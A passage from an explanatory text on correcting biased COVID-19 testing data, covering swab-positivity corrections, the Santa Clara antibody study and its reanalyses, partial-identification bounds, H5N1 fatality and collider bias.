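The last step applies the regional δ to the local counts. Multiplying the odds of 0.0202 by 21 gives odds of 0.424, or a probability of 0.424/1.424 = 29.8%. If 29.8% of the infected people took a test and 300 tests were positive, about 300/0.298 = 1,007 people were infected. This is seven too high because the estimate of $\nu$ treated the whole population as uninfected. Repeating the calculation with 98,993 uninfected people instead of 100,000 gives 1,000.

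If δ were known exactly, the 300 positives would give an interval of roughly 910 to 1,100 infections. A random survey of 500 people in the same area would find five positives on average, which would give an interval of about 300 to 2,300. But δ is never known exactly, and any error in it carries over to the estimate of infections. The limits for δ from the invented REACT round, 3.4 and 2.8, would give local estimates of about 800 and 1,200 infections respectively. Nicholson and colleagues therefore average the local estimate over all plausible values of δ, weighting each value by its probability.

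The model can also account for measurement bias in the swabs. One version allows for false positives and false negatives, and another for the timing of PCR results. People can test positive for weeks after they stop being infectious, so the researchers used published data on the course of infection to convert the number of people who would test positive into the number who were infectious.

Selection bias and measurement bias can also have opposite effects on an estimate. *Chronic Disease Monitoring* describes this in laboratory records of diabetes. People who go for a blood test are more likely to have diabetes, which raises the apparent prevalence, but patients whose medicine works can have normal results, which lowers it.

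### How well the corrected figures matched REACT

Nicholson and colleagues compared their local estimates with REACT's local results in five survey rounds, starting in November 2020. The average bias was −0.08 percentage points in round 7, −0.07 in round 8, 0.01 in round 9, 0.03 in round 10 and 0 in round 11. Uncorrected positivity was well above REACT's figures.

This is a weaker test than it looks. The researchers used REACT's local results only for checking, but they had estimated δ from the regional totals of the same rounds. Because δ makes the regional estimate agree with REACT, the errors of the local authorities within a region should nearly cancel. The comparison therefore tests whether the method puts the infections in the right places within each region. The evidence on this is mostly visual. In plots of individual local authorities, the corrected estimates agreed with REACT's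 and had narrower intervals.

Two further checks are more informative. In one, the researchers left out REACT's round 8, from January 2021, and estimated δ for those weeks from the other rounds. The local estimates became less precise, but their average bias was only 0.05 points. In the other, they pooled all the REACT data into a single national series for δ, and the local estimates were still very accurate. So a regular national survey would probably have been enough to correct the local counts in England that winter.

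The method still assumes that δ is the same across a region. Suppose that people in one town can't afford to stay at home after a positive result, so only 20% of the infected take a test there, compared with 30% in the rest of the region. If the town has 200 positives, the method estimates about 670 infections instead of 1,000. Nicholson and colleagues name socioeconomic status as a likely influence on both infection and testing. *Inferring Locations and Correcting Bias in Infectious Disease Data Using Human Mobility* (2026) includes a stronger effect of this kind in a simulated epidemic, where an infected person's chance of appearing in the case counts rises with income but stays between 10% and 90%.

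### Changes in testing and the reproduction number

The reproduction number R is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Since R concerns change over time, it may seem that a steady undercount would do no harm. Dempsey (2020), in *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data*, studied when this is true, using an approximate formula:

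$$R \approx 1 + D \times \log\left(\frac{\text{new cases today}}{\text{new cases yesterday}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the average time from catching the virus to no longer being infectious, which is ten days in Dempsey's simulations.

If the number of infections among the 100,000 people stays at 1,000, R is 1. In the second week the area opens a new test centre, and the share of uninfected people who take a test doubles from 2% to 4%. If δ stays at 3.04, the share of infected people who take one rises from 30% to 47%. Positive tests then rise by 56%, from 300 to 467 a week. Spread over seven days, this growth gives an R of about 1.6. Positivity falls from 13.2% to 10.5%, and using it in the formula gives an R of about 0.7. The first estimate implies a growing epidemic and the second a shrinking one, although only the number of tests has changed.

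In this case, the method of Nicholson and colleagues correctly estimates about 1,000 infections again in the second week, because the extra negative tests raise $\nu$. The method is less accurate if the new test centre attracts a different kind of person. Suppose the extra tests go to people regardless of symptoms, so that 32% of the infected and 4% of the others now take one. The true $\delta$ drops to 2.4. An analyst who still used 3.04 would estimate 690 infections and report a fall of nearly a third.

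In early April 2020, Indiana offered tests only to recent overseas travellers and to people with symptoms who also met another condition, such as being over 65 or an essential worker. By mid-June anyone could get a test. Dempsey estimated that a fever made white men about 50 times as likely to take a test in early April, but only ten times as likely by the end of the year. Suhail and Afzal (2021), in *Incorporating and addressing testing bias within estimates of epidemic dynamics for SARS-CoV-2*, explain how the bias towards people with symptoms shrinks. When tests are scarce, they go mostly to people with strong symptoms. Once most of those people have been tested, the remaining tests go to everyone else.

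Positivity gives the wrong growth rate even when testing policy is fixed. If infections in the example double from 1,000 to 2,000 while 30% of infected people and 2% of others continue to take a test, positivity rises from 13.2% to 23.4%, an increase of 78% instead of 100%. Dempsey shows that the errors of successive days cancel when prevalence, testing effort and swab accuracy all stay constant, but constant prevalence means there is no change to measure. In the simulations, the bias grew sharply once infected people were more than twice as likely as others to take a test.

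Nicholson and colleagues used their corrected figures to estimate R for every local authority, and checked the results against the change in case numbers a week later. The rank correlation was 0.73 in places with more than 500 cases per 100,000 people and 0.29 in places with 200 or fewer. The check is imperfect because raw case numbers also change with the amount of testing.

### Millions of American tests and one random survey

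Regular random swabbing was rare outside the United Kingdom. By June 2021, Indiana and Ohio were the only US states that had swabbed a statewide random sample. Dempsey used Indiana's survey to evaluate ordinary testing and concluded that the millions of swab tests in the United States estimated prevalence about as accurately as a small random sample would have.

Between 25 and 29 April 2020, Indiana ran 19,649 ordinary tests, equal to 0.3% of its population. Dempsey assumed that infected people were 1.5 times as likely as others to be tested, and that the swabs missed 13% of infections and gave a false positive for 2.4% of uninfected people. Under these assumptions, the tests had an effective sample size of 168. Raising the number of tests to 1% of the population and cutting the factor from 1.5 to 1.2 would increase the effective sample size only to 1,025, or to 863 if expanding testing quickly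 also led to worse swabbing that missed 20% of infections.

The factor of 1.5 was too low. The state's random survey over the same five days estimated prevalence at 1.81%. Dempsey gives the positivity of ordinary tests as 11.7%, or 11.0% after allowing for the assumed test errors. The adjusted figure is 9.2 points above the survey's, an error typical of a random sample of two people. For the two figures to agree, infected people must have been about six times as likely to take a test.

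Dempsey then tried to remove the bias by reweighting. The random survey had recorded age, sex, race, fever, earlier positive tests and known cases in the household. Only 1.8% of its participants had had a fever, compared with 17% of a separate group of 898 people who came forward for swabs in minority communities a few days later. Dempsey used that group to represent the people who take ordinary tests. Weighting on all these variables lowered the estimate from 11.0% to 6.2%. A second version, which used the Delphi-Facebook survey to describe the population and left out earlier positive tests and household cases, gave 4.9%, but both estimates are still far above 1.81%.

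The assumed false positive rate of 2.4% also makes these results look better than they are. Only 1.4% of the women in the random survey tested positive, so the rate there must have been lower. With fewer false positives to subtract, the reweighted estimates would be higher.

Dempsey's reweighting used the random survey only to estimate how common fever and the other characteristics were. Nicholson and colleagues measured the bias directly from the swab results of their random sample. Kawano and colleagues' experiment in California also showed the advantage of recording the outcome itself.

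Dempsey also worked backwards from deaths and got a closer estimate, 1.17% for the last week of April. But the calculation requires the share of infected people who die, and the figure for Indiana came from the same random survey.

### Corrections without a random sample

Most countries had no random survey, and several researchers looked for ways to estimate prevalence without one. Positivity overstates prevalence and the case rate understates it, so *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* multiplies positivity by the share of the population tested, raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is one half, the result is the geometric mean of positivity and cases per head. For the 100,000 people, this gives 2.0%, twice the true prevalence. A power of 0.68 would give the correct 1%, but finding that power requires an independent measure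 of prevalence.

Díaz–Pachón and Rao (2020), in *A simple correction for COVID-19 sampling bias*, replaced the random sample with assumptions about symptoms. They assume that nearly everybody with strong symptoms takes a test and that nearly all of these people are infected. The tests then show how many people in the population have symptoms, and everyone else is counted as having none. If the tests give no information about infection among people without symptoms, the method treats every infection rate from 0 to 100% in that group as equally likely and uses the average, 50%. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known.

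The correction was tested on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which 3,063 people were swabbed in early 2020. Of these, 634 (about 21%) tested positive, and 306 of the positives had symptoms. A sample of only those 306 people has a positivity of 100%, which the correction lowers to 54.9%. The people with symptoms account for 9.9 points of that, and the other 45 come from assuming that half of everyone else on board was infected. About 12% of the people without symptoms were actually infected. In the area of 100,000 people, the same reasoning from the 300 positive cases would give a prevalence of about 50%.

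When the tests include people without symptoms, the method uses the share of positives among them and works better. In *Correcting prevalence estimation for biased sampling with testing errors*, Zhou, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues (2023) built on this version and dropped the assumption that everybody with symptoms is infected. They treated 99,232 Israelis tested in the spring of 2020 as a complete population, with a true prevalence of 26.6% under one set of assumed error rates, and drew samples in which three quarters of the people had symptoms. Positivity in these samples was 71%. When the sample included everybody with symptoms, the corrected estimate was 24.8%, close to the true prevalence.

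When the sample included only some of them, the estimate was 48.6%. In that case, the share of the population with symptoms is unknown, so the method uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible values. That midpoint was 38%, while the true share was 2%. A random survey that asked only about symptoms, with no swabs, would have corrected this mistake.

Both versions of the method also assume that infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms are equally likely to take a test. Contact tracing breaks this assumption because it leads people without symptoms to get tested when they are more likely to be infected.

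### Who agrees to a random swab

Random surveys also have a selection problem, because many people decline the invitation. Buitrago-Garcia, Salanti and Low (2022), in *Studies of prevalence*, advise checking for selection bias both in whom researchers invite and in who takes part. In Indiana, 3,658 of the 15,495 people invited (24%) took part. The problem is serious, since the vaccine surveys, with response rates of 8% or less, failed badly.

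Non-response bias in REACT would also bias the estimates from the method of Nicholson and colleagues. If infected people are 1.5 times as likely as others to accept a swab from REACT, the survey's estimate will be about 1.5% when the true prevalence is 1%. The δ calculated from it will be too low, and every local estimate will be about 50% too high. Comparing those estimates with REACT's own results could not reveal the error. REACT and the ONS both adjusted for non-response, but the vaccine surveys did too and were still biased.

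Some evidence on the size of the problem comes from Qatar, where a health agency recruited people by random sampling and by open invitation within two days. In *COVID-19 Surveillance in the Primary Health Care Population of Qatar*, A/Qotba, Al Nuaimi and colleagues (2021) report that only about 10% of a random sample came for a swab on the first day in May 2020, so the agency invited all its registered patients for the second. Of the 841 people who answered the open invitation, 13.3% tested positive, compared with 6.9% of the 260 from the random sample. The volunteers were also much more likely to have had recent contact with a suspected or confirmed case (32% against 13%).

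Inviting people at random still removed a good deal of bias, even though very few responded, but the remaining bias is unknown. A/Qotba and colleagues also give a weighted prevalence of 0.8% for the random sample, but this figure is doubtful. All 18 positives were non-Qatari men between 18 and 59, who made up 62% of the sample, so about 11% of these men tested positive. For the prevalence to be 0.8%, they would have to be only 7% of the registered population, but most residents of Qatar are foreign men of working age.

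The gap was much smaller in a similar comparison in Iceland in spring 2020, where 0.8% of the 10,797 people who answered an open invitation tested positive, compared with 0.6% of a random sample of 2,283.

Organisers can look for this bias by offering randomly chosen groups different payments for taking part. If the people who take part for a small payment differ in their risk of infection from those who take part for a large one, willingness to take part is related to risk, and the survey is biased. This method requires no information about the people who stayed away.

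### Wastewater after the surveys ended

Both REACT and the ONS survey had ended by early 2024. Without a random survey, nobody can measure δ again, and the values from 2020 and 2021 are not reliable for a period when far fewer people take PCR tests. Swabs from hospitals and clinics can still show that infections are rising, but their positivity cannot be reliably converted into prevalence.

Sewage is a cheaper source of data. Infected people shed the virus whether or not they have symptoms, and everybody connected to a treatment works contributes to its samples, so wastewater largely avoids selection bias. The difficulty is measurement, because a given amount of virus does not correspond to a fixed number of infections. *Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance* (Li, Diggle and Blangiardo, 2024) compared the amount of virus in English wastewater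 with the corrected prevalence figures of Nicholson and colleagues in 307 local authorities between June 2021 and March 2022. The two rose and fell together in 260 of them, but the strength of the relationship varied a lot between places.

Li and colleagues tested how well their model could estimate local prevalence with less data. They gave it 20 weeks of complete data, then hid the local prevalence for the next 20. With wastewater data alone, the model consistently underestimated prevalence. With weekly national prevalence alone, it did reasonably well, and adding wastewater data reduced its typical error by 12%. The reduction was largest in Yorkshire and the Humber, at 28%, and there was none in the East of England.

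They also varied how often the survey took place. When national figures arrived every five weeks instead of every week, the typical error rose by about 40%, even though the wastewater data were still weekly. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a small random survey running between epidemics, partly because the relationship between wastewater and prevalence is likely to change over time and will need recalibrating. Where a country cannot afford a survey, they suggest using wastewater only to detect changes, which can then prompt more testing in the affected places.

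## Antibody surveys and death rates: estimating how many people had been infected

A swab test detects a virus only while a person is infected. To work out how deadly a disease is, researchers need to know how many people have ever caught it, including those who recovered at home without a test. Blood samples can reveal past infections because the antibodies that the immune system makes against a virus remain in the blood for months. In April 2020, an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that COVID-19 was far more widespread and far less deadly than other figures implied. Statisticians were still reanalysing its data in 2026.

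### Case fatality and infection fatality

The case fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of confirmed cases. The infection fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of people infected, tested or not. On 3 March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that 3.4% of confirmed COVID-19 cases had died. In Italy the share reached 12.5% by 6 April. Early tests went mostly to sicker people, so both figures overstated an infected person's risk of dying.

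The delay between infection and death has the opposite effect. Santa Clara County recorded 50 COVID-19 deaths by 10 April 2020 and 94 by 22 April. Many of those who died in between were already infected at the start of the month, so dividing the earlier count by the number of infections up to 1 April gives about half the death rate that the later count gives. Researchers usually allow for this by comparing infections up to one date with deaths up to about three weeks later.

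Death counts can also be wrong. Modi, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths in Italian towns in 2020 with those in earlier years. They estimated that COVID-19 had killed between 59,000 and 62,000 people by 9 September, while the official count was 36,000.

Nearly everyone on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* was swabbed. About 700 people caught the virus and about 14 of them died, or 2%. Counting only the half or so who had symptoms when they tested positive would have given a death rate of about 4%. Because deaths came later than positive tests, the rate was only 0.3% on 20 February, when two of the 634 people who had tested positive had died.

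The fatality rate on the ship is too high to apply to a whole country, because more than half of the people on board were 60 or older. It is also imprecise, because it is based on so few deaths. Modi and colleagues combined fatality rates from the ship with Italian test results and estimated that 29% of the people in Lombardy had caught the virus (interval 15% to 52%). About 0.29% of the region's population had died, which implies an infection fatality rate of 1%, with a range of about 0.6% to 1.9%.

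### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara County

Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, tried to count infections directly. They used Facebook advertisements aimed at county residents and registered 3,285 adults within 24 hours. Each adult could bring one child from the same household. On 3 and 4 April 2020 the volunteers drove to two parks and a church, where staff took a few drops of blood through the car window. Of the 3,330 people with usable results, 50 (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies.

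The volunteers were not representative of the county. Women made up 63% of the sample but 50% of the population. Hispanic people made up 8% of the sample and 26% of the population, and people over 64 made up 5% and 13%. Bendavid and colleagues weighted the results by sex, race and zip code, which raised the estimate from 1.5% to 2.8%. They then corrected for errors in the test under three sets of assumptions about its accuracy and got estimates from 2.5% to 4.2%.

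These percentages meant that 48,000 to 81,000 people in the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times the 956 confirmed cases. Bendavid and colleagues projected about 100 deaths by 22 April, which gave an infection fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%. Estimates from places with larger outbreaks were between 0.5% and 1%.

Much of the increase from weighting came from very few people. Of the 266 Hispanic participants, 13 (4.9%) tested positive, compared with 1.0% of white participants. Weighting by race alone would raise the estimate to about 2.3%, and those 13 people would account for more than half of that estimate. A few false positives among them would therefore have greatly affected the result for the whole county.

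### Correcting for errors in the antibody test

A positive result comes either from an infected person whom the test detects or from an uninfected person whom it wrongly flags. If $\pi$ is the prevalence (here, the share of people who have ever been infected) and $p$ the positivity, then

$$p = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

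$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If 1.5% of tests are positive, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 99.5%, the formula gives 0.010/0.795, or about 1.3%. If the specificity is 98.5%, the estimate is zero. At 98% it is −0.6%, which is impossible.

One percentage point of specificity matters because nearly all of the 3,330 volunteers were uninfected. A specificity of 99.5% produces about 17 false positives, while 98.5% produces about 50, as many positives as the survey found. Sensitivity matters much less. With the specificity at 99.5%, changing the sensitivity to 70% or 90% moves the estimate only to 1.4% or 1.1%.

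The first version of the study had little evidence about specificity. The manufacturer had tested 371 blood samples from before the pandemic and reported 369 negatives, and Stanford's laboratory had found 30 negatives out of 30. Combined, these results give a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.3% to 99.9%. The survey could therefore plausibly have had anywhere from about 3 to 57 false positives.

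Andrew Gelman raised this problem on 19 April 2020, two days after the study appeared, in a blog post, *Concerns with that Stanford study of coronavirus prevalence* (2020). He also argued that the researchers owed the public an apology, which became the best-known part of the dispute. In *Stanford medical school professor misrepresents what I wrote* (2024), he restated the technical point that Bendavid and colleagues had allowed for false positives, but had not properly allowed for uncertainty about how common they were.

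Their first intervals came from the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the best estimate and so always gives intervals that extend equally far in both directions. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for prevalence in Santa Clara has a second peak at zero, where nearly all the positives are false. The delta method can miss that peak because it uses only the formula's behavior near the best estimate.

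### The revision and the Bayesian analysis

Bendavid and colleagues posted a revised version at the end of April. By then they had gathered 13 sets of known negative samples, in which 3,308 of 3,324 samples tested negative, and three sets from known patients, in which 130 of 157 tested positive. They also replaced the delta method with a bootstrap. A computer drew new samples at random from the survey and from the two groups of known samples, applied the formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

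The new estimate was 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) without weighting and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.7%) with weighting. The weighted estimate implied about 54,000 infections, or 55 (26 to 95) for every confirmed case. With 94 deaths by 22 April, the infection fatality rate was 0.17%.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, applied a different method, Bayesian analysis, to the same data. This method starts with a probability for every possible value of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, then weights each combination of values by how well it predicts the 50 positives in the survey, the 399 negatives among 401 known negative samples, and the 103 positives among 122 samples from known patients.

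At a specificity of 98.5%, the expected number of false positives in 401 samples is six, but the laboratories saw two. The probability of exactly two is about a sixth of what it would be at a specificity of 99.5%. A specificity of 98.5% therefore gets less weight but remains possible, and so does a prevalence near zero. Adding up the weights over all combinations gives a probability for each prevalence. The data from the first version gave a 95% probability that prevalence was between 0% and 1.8%.

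The 13 sets in the larger collection of test data did not agree. One had no false positives in 1,102 samples, where a specificity of 99.5% would be expected to produce about five. Another had four in 150. The bootstrap had pooled the sets as if the test always made errors at the same rate. Gelman and Carpenter used a hierarchical model, which gives each laboratory its own error rates and estimates from the data how much those rates vary.

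With weak assumptions about the variation, the interval for prevalence was 0% to 16%. Three sets of samples from known patients were too few to rule out that the test, as the survey team used it, had detected fewer than a tenth of past infections. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and assumed instead that the test would usually detect between about 78% and 87% of past infections, which narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%.

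The result depends on that assumption, which is a fair objection to the Bayesian method. They replied that pooling also rests on an assumption, that error rates do not vary at all. Given the data from the 13 laboratories, the pooling assumption looks worse.

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of positive tests | 1.5% | 1.1–2.0% |
| Bendavid and colleagues, first version, weighted | 2.5–4.2% | 1.8–5.7% |
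| Bendavid and colleagues, revised, unweighted | 1.2% | 0.7–1.8% |
| Bendavid and colleagues, revised, weighted | 2.8% | 1.3–4.7% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, first test data, unweighted | – | 0–1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, revised test data, unweighted | 1.6% | 0.1–2.1% |

Gelman and Carpenter also wrote a model that adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity and zip code, but could not apply it because the individual records were not public. The records were still not public in March 2026, when Gelman and Vehtari updated their reanalysis, *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (2022). The journal version of the study, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), added age to the weights, and its estimate was still 2.8%, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.2%.

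Bendavid and colleagues responded well to the claim that the true figure might be zero by pointing out that the county already had about 1,000 confirmed cases. Their survey also contains strong evidence that their reply did not fully use. Of the 60 volunteers who had lost their sense of smell in the previous two weeks, 13 (22%) tested positive. False positives alone would have produced fewer than one. So about a quarter of the survey's 50 positives were almost certainly real, which puts the infected share of the volunteers above 0.4%.

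### Who volunteered for a blood test

The same 13 people point to a second problem. Only about one in 2,000 residents was a confirmed case, yet 13 of the 3,330 volunteers had antibodies and a recent loss of smell. The county may have had many undetected infections, or people who suspected they had been infected may have been more eager to volunteer because swab tests were hard to get. Both are probably true, and the survey can't show how much each contributed.

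Bendavid and colleagues estimated how their result would change if the advertisement had tripled the share of volunteers with a recent cough and fever. Excluding the extra volunteers would have removed two positives, or four if they counted symptoms over two months, and lowered the weighted estimate only from 2.8% to 2.7% or 2.6%. But cough and fever are common in many illnesses, and the same calculation for loss of smell removes about eight of the 50 positives.

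They also argued that the bias could go the other way. The registration link had spread quickly in wealthy neighbourhoods, and many of the people who came looked healthy. Essential workers may have had less time to drive to a test site.

*A statistical model of COVID-19 testing in populations* puts test errors and biased recruitment into one formula. Let $k$ be the number of times likelier an infected person is than an uninfected one to be tested, a ratio much like the one behind δ in the English swab data. Then

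$$\pi = \frac{p - (1-\text{specificity})}{k\,(\text{sensitivity} - p) + p - (1-\text{specificity})}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. With the Santa Clara figures, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, the estimate is 1.3% if $k$ is 1, 0.6% if $k$ is 2, and 2.5% if $k$ is 0.5, meaning infected people were half as likely to volunteer. More data on the test's accuracy would not narrow this range, because the laboratory samples used to measure accuracy don't show who answered a Facebook advertisement.

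An example from Germany in the same paper shows how measuring $k$ against a random sample can fail. Researchers had drawn 600 adults at random from Gangelt, a town of 12,597, and tested 919 people from their households. After correction for test errors, 15.5% had been infected. In about the same week, 10% of ordinary tests across the surrounding state were positive. Because Gangelt had an unusually large outbreak, comparing the two gives a $k$ of about 0.6, which would wrongly suggest that infected people were less likely than others to get a test. The comparison works only if the random sample and the ordinary tests come from the same population.

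Seven people had died in Gangelt, which gives an infection fatality rate of 0.36%. The published interval, from 0.29% to 0.45%, covers only the uncertainty in the number of infections. Chance variation in a count of seven deaths would alone allow a rate from about 0.14% to 0.74%.

Deaths provide a rough check on the Santa Clara estimate. If the infection fatality rate was between 0.5% and 1%, the 94 deaths imply between 9,400 and 18,800 infections, or 0.5% to 1.0% of the population. That is a third or less of the weighted estimate, and between 10 and 20 infections per confirmed case. These figures would be too low if the county missed many deaths.

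Other evidence fits the lower figures. Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, used the fall in each US state's positivity rate as testing expanded to estimate infections among untested people. They estimated 12 infections for every identified case in the first wave. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA*, a survey of households around Seattle in August 2020, estimated about five infections per identified case and an infection fatality rate of about 0.8%. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* found antibodies in one of 1,000 blood donors and one of 387 hospital patients in the San Francisco Bay Area in early April. Those groups have biases of their own. Blood donors, for example, have to be healthy.

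### Bounds that assume little about untested people

Every estimate so far required a number that nobody knew well, such as $k$ or the fatality rate. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, the economists Manski and Molinari (2020) objected to reporting single figures that depend on poorly supported assumptions. They used partial identification, which finds the full range of values consistent with the data and with assumptions that nearly everyone would accept.

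By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested 0.5% of its population. Without any assumption about the other 99.5%, their infection rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%, so the test data barely narrowed the possible rate for the whole state. Manski and Molinari added a few mild assumptions. They assumed that every positive swab was correct and that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative swab were infected. They also assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since doctors mostly tested those with symptoms or known contact with an infected person.

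Let $t$ be the share of the population tested and $q$ the positivity. The lowest possible infection rate counts only the people who took a test:

$$\text{lower bound} = t \times [\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)\,]$$

The highest gives everybody the highest rate that the tested people could have:

$$\text{upper bound} = q + 0.4\,(1-q)$$

For Illinois, $q$ was 19.5%, so the upper bound is 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805, or 51.7%. The lower bound is about 0.1%.

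| By 6 April 2020 | Share tested | Positive tests | Possible infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1–51.7% |
| New York State | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8–64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3–51.0% |

In Illinois this range runs from fewer than 20,000 people to about 6.5 million. It reflects missing information rather than chance, so it is not a confidence interval. Testing more people with symptoms would have narrowed it very little.

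The assumption about false negatives accounts for much of the width of the bounds. If only 10% of the people with negative swabs had been infected, the upper bound for Illinois would have been about 28%. Expert opinion on infections without symptoms narrowed the bounds only slightly. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, guessed that 25% to 50% of infections caused no symptoms. Using his guess raises the lower bound for New York from 0.8% to 1.1% and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

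By the same reasoning, Manski and Molinari found that between 0.1% and 8.6% of infected Italians had died by 6 April. The upper limit is well below the 12.5% death rate among confirmed cases, and they could calculate it without knowing how many infections Italy had missed. It relies on the official death count, though. If that count was as incomplete in April as Modi and colleagues found it to be by September, the upper limit rises to about 14%. The range also leaves out people who were infected by 6 April but died later.

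The two ends of such a range call for very different government decisions. If 60% of Italy's 60 million people eventually caught the virus, a fatality rate of 0.1% would mean about 36,000 deaths, and one of 8.6% would mean about 3 million. If half the population had already been infected, the epidemic would soon slow down by itself, but if only 0.3% had been, it would have barely begun. The confirmed cases could not show which was true, and a random sample would have helped a government more than a better model of the existing tests. Manski and Molinari recommended random testing and better measurement of false negatives.

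Others added assumptions to get a usable number. Benatia and colleagues' factor of 12 would mean that roughly 1% of people in Illinois had been infected, near the bottom of the range. That estimate is much more useful if testing reached new groups of people in the way their method assumes.

### H5N1 bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu presents the same problem with far fewer cases. Between 2003 and August 2025, the WHO counted 990 confirmed human infections, of whom 475 (48%) died. In Cambodia, the share was about six in ten. In the United States, 70 people had tested positive by the middle of 2025, and one (1.4%) had died.

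Part of the gap comes from how cases were found. Many of the Cambodian patients were tested because they were seriously ill in hospital, while American health departments monitored workers on farms with infected cows or poultry and found many people whose main symptom was red eyes. The viruses also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to selection alone.

Antibody surveys show that the American count missed infections too. In November 2024 the CDC reported that eight of 115 workers (7%) from dairy farms with infected cows in Michigan and Colorado had antibodies. Only four of the eight remembered being ill. In February 2025 it reported antibodies in three of 150 cattle vets, none of whom recalled symptoms. Specificity matters as much at these low rates as it did in Santa Clara, since a test with 98% specificity would produce about three false positives among 150 uninfected vets.

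These surveys suggest that the fatality rate among infected American farm workers is below 1.4%, but they can't determine the exact rate because the participants were not a random sample of exposed workers. They also don't show how many infections go undetected in Cambodia. If Cambodian doctors found only one infection in ten, the fatality rate there would be about 6% instead of 60%, which is still several times the fatality rate of COVID-19 in 2020.

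## Risk factors for COVID-19 found among people who were tested or in hospital

The surveys and tests described so far aimed to estimate one number, such as the share of a population infected. To find out who was most at risk, researchers also compared infected people with others by job, medication, weight and smoking. Most used records of people who had taken a test, gone to hospital or volunteered for a study. Selection can distort these comparisons more than it distorts an estimate of a single number, because it can create an association between two things that are unrelated in the population.

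### Colliders

A collider is a variable that two other variables influence. The name comes from causal diagrams, where arrows run from causes to effects and two arrowheads meet at the collider. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the population but strongly correlated among the pupils, because a pupil who is bad at sport probably got in for academic ability.

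Taking a COVID-19 test is a collider if both a person's job and their illness affect whether they take one. People can easily mistake a collider for a confounder, which affects both the risk factor and the outcome. Researchers should adjust for confounders, but adjusting for a collider introduces bias. Analyzing only tested people has the same effect as adjusting for testing.

Until late April 2020, the United Kingdom tested mainly front-line health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care. Griffith and colleagues use this policy to show how selective testing can bias a sample. Suppose 1,000 health workers and 9,000 other people are infected, and 10% of each group become severely ill. All the health workers and all the severely ill people in the other group get tested, but only 10% of the mildly ill people in the other group do.

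| | Infected | Severe | Mild | Severe and tested | Mild and tested | Severe share of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Others | 9,000 | 900 | 8,100 | 900 | 810 | 53% |

In the test records, health workers seem to have less than a fifth of other people's risk of severe illness, although the true risk is 10% for both groups. If heavier exposure to the virus doubled health workers' true risk to 20%, their risk would still seem much lower than everyone else's.

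Reweighting corrects this if the analyst knows the testing probabilities. Each of the 810 mildly ill people outside health care then counts ten times, which gives 900 severe cases among 9,000 people, or 10%.

Griffith and colleagues give a formula for the false association when the risk factor and the outcome are unrelated in the population. Let $p_{11}$ be the chance that a severely ill health worker enters the data, $p_{10}$ the chance for a mildly ill health worker, and $p_{01}$ and $p_{00}$ the same chances for severely and mildly ill people in other jobs. The odds ratio in the selected data is then

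$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{00} \times p_{11}}{p_{10} \times p_{01}}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Here it is (0.1 × 1)/(1 × 1) = 0.1.

The formula also shows when selection does not distort the comparison. Suppose severe illness makes people ten times as likely to take a test, whatever their job, and health work makes them five times as likely, however ill they are. The chances might be 2% for mildly ill people in other jobs, 20% for severely ill people in other jobs, 10% for mildly ill health workers and 100% for severely ill health workers. The odds ratio is then exactly 1. Severe illness appears far more common in the records than it is, at 53% in both groups, but there is no false difference between the groups. Griffith and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the two effects would multiply this exactly in practice.

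### Blood-pressure drugs in a symptom app

Nearly 7 million people in the United Kingdom were prescribed ACE inhibitors or the related angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs), which lower blood pressure, in 2019. The virus enters cells through a molecule called ACE2, and some scientists feared that the drugs increased the amount of ACE2. In March 2020, King's College London and the company ZOE launched an app in which people reported their health every day. Steves (2020), in *ACE inhibitors and COVID-19*, reported that among 2.2 million users, those who took either type of drug were twice as likely to report COVID-19 symptoms as those who took no blood-pressure medication. Steves found no such difference among users who had been tested.

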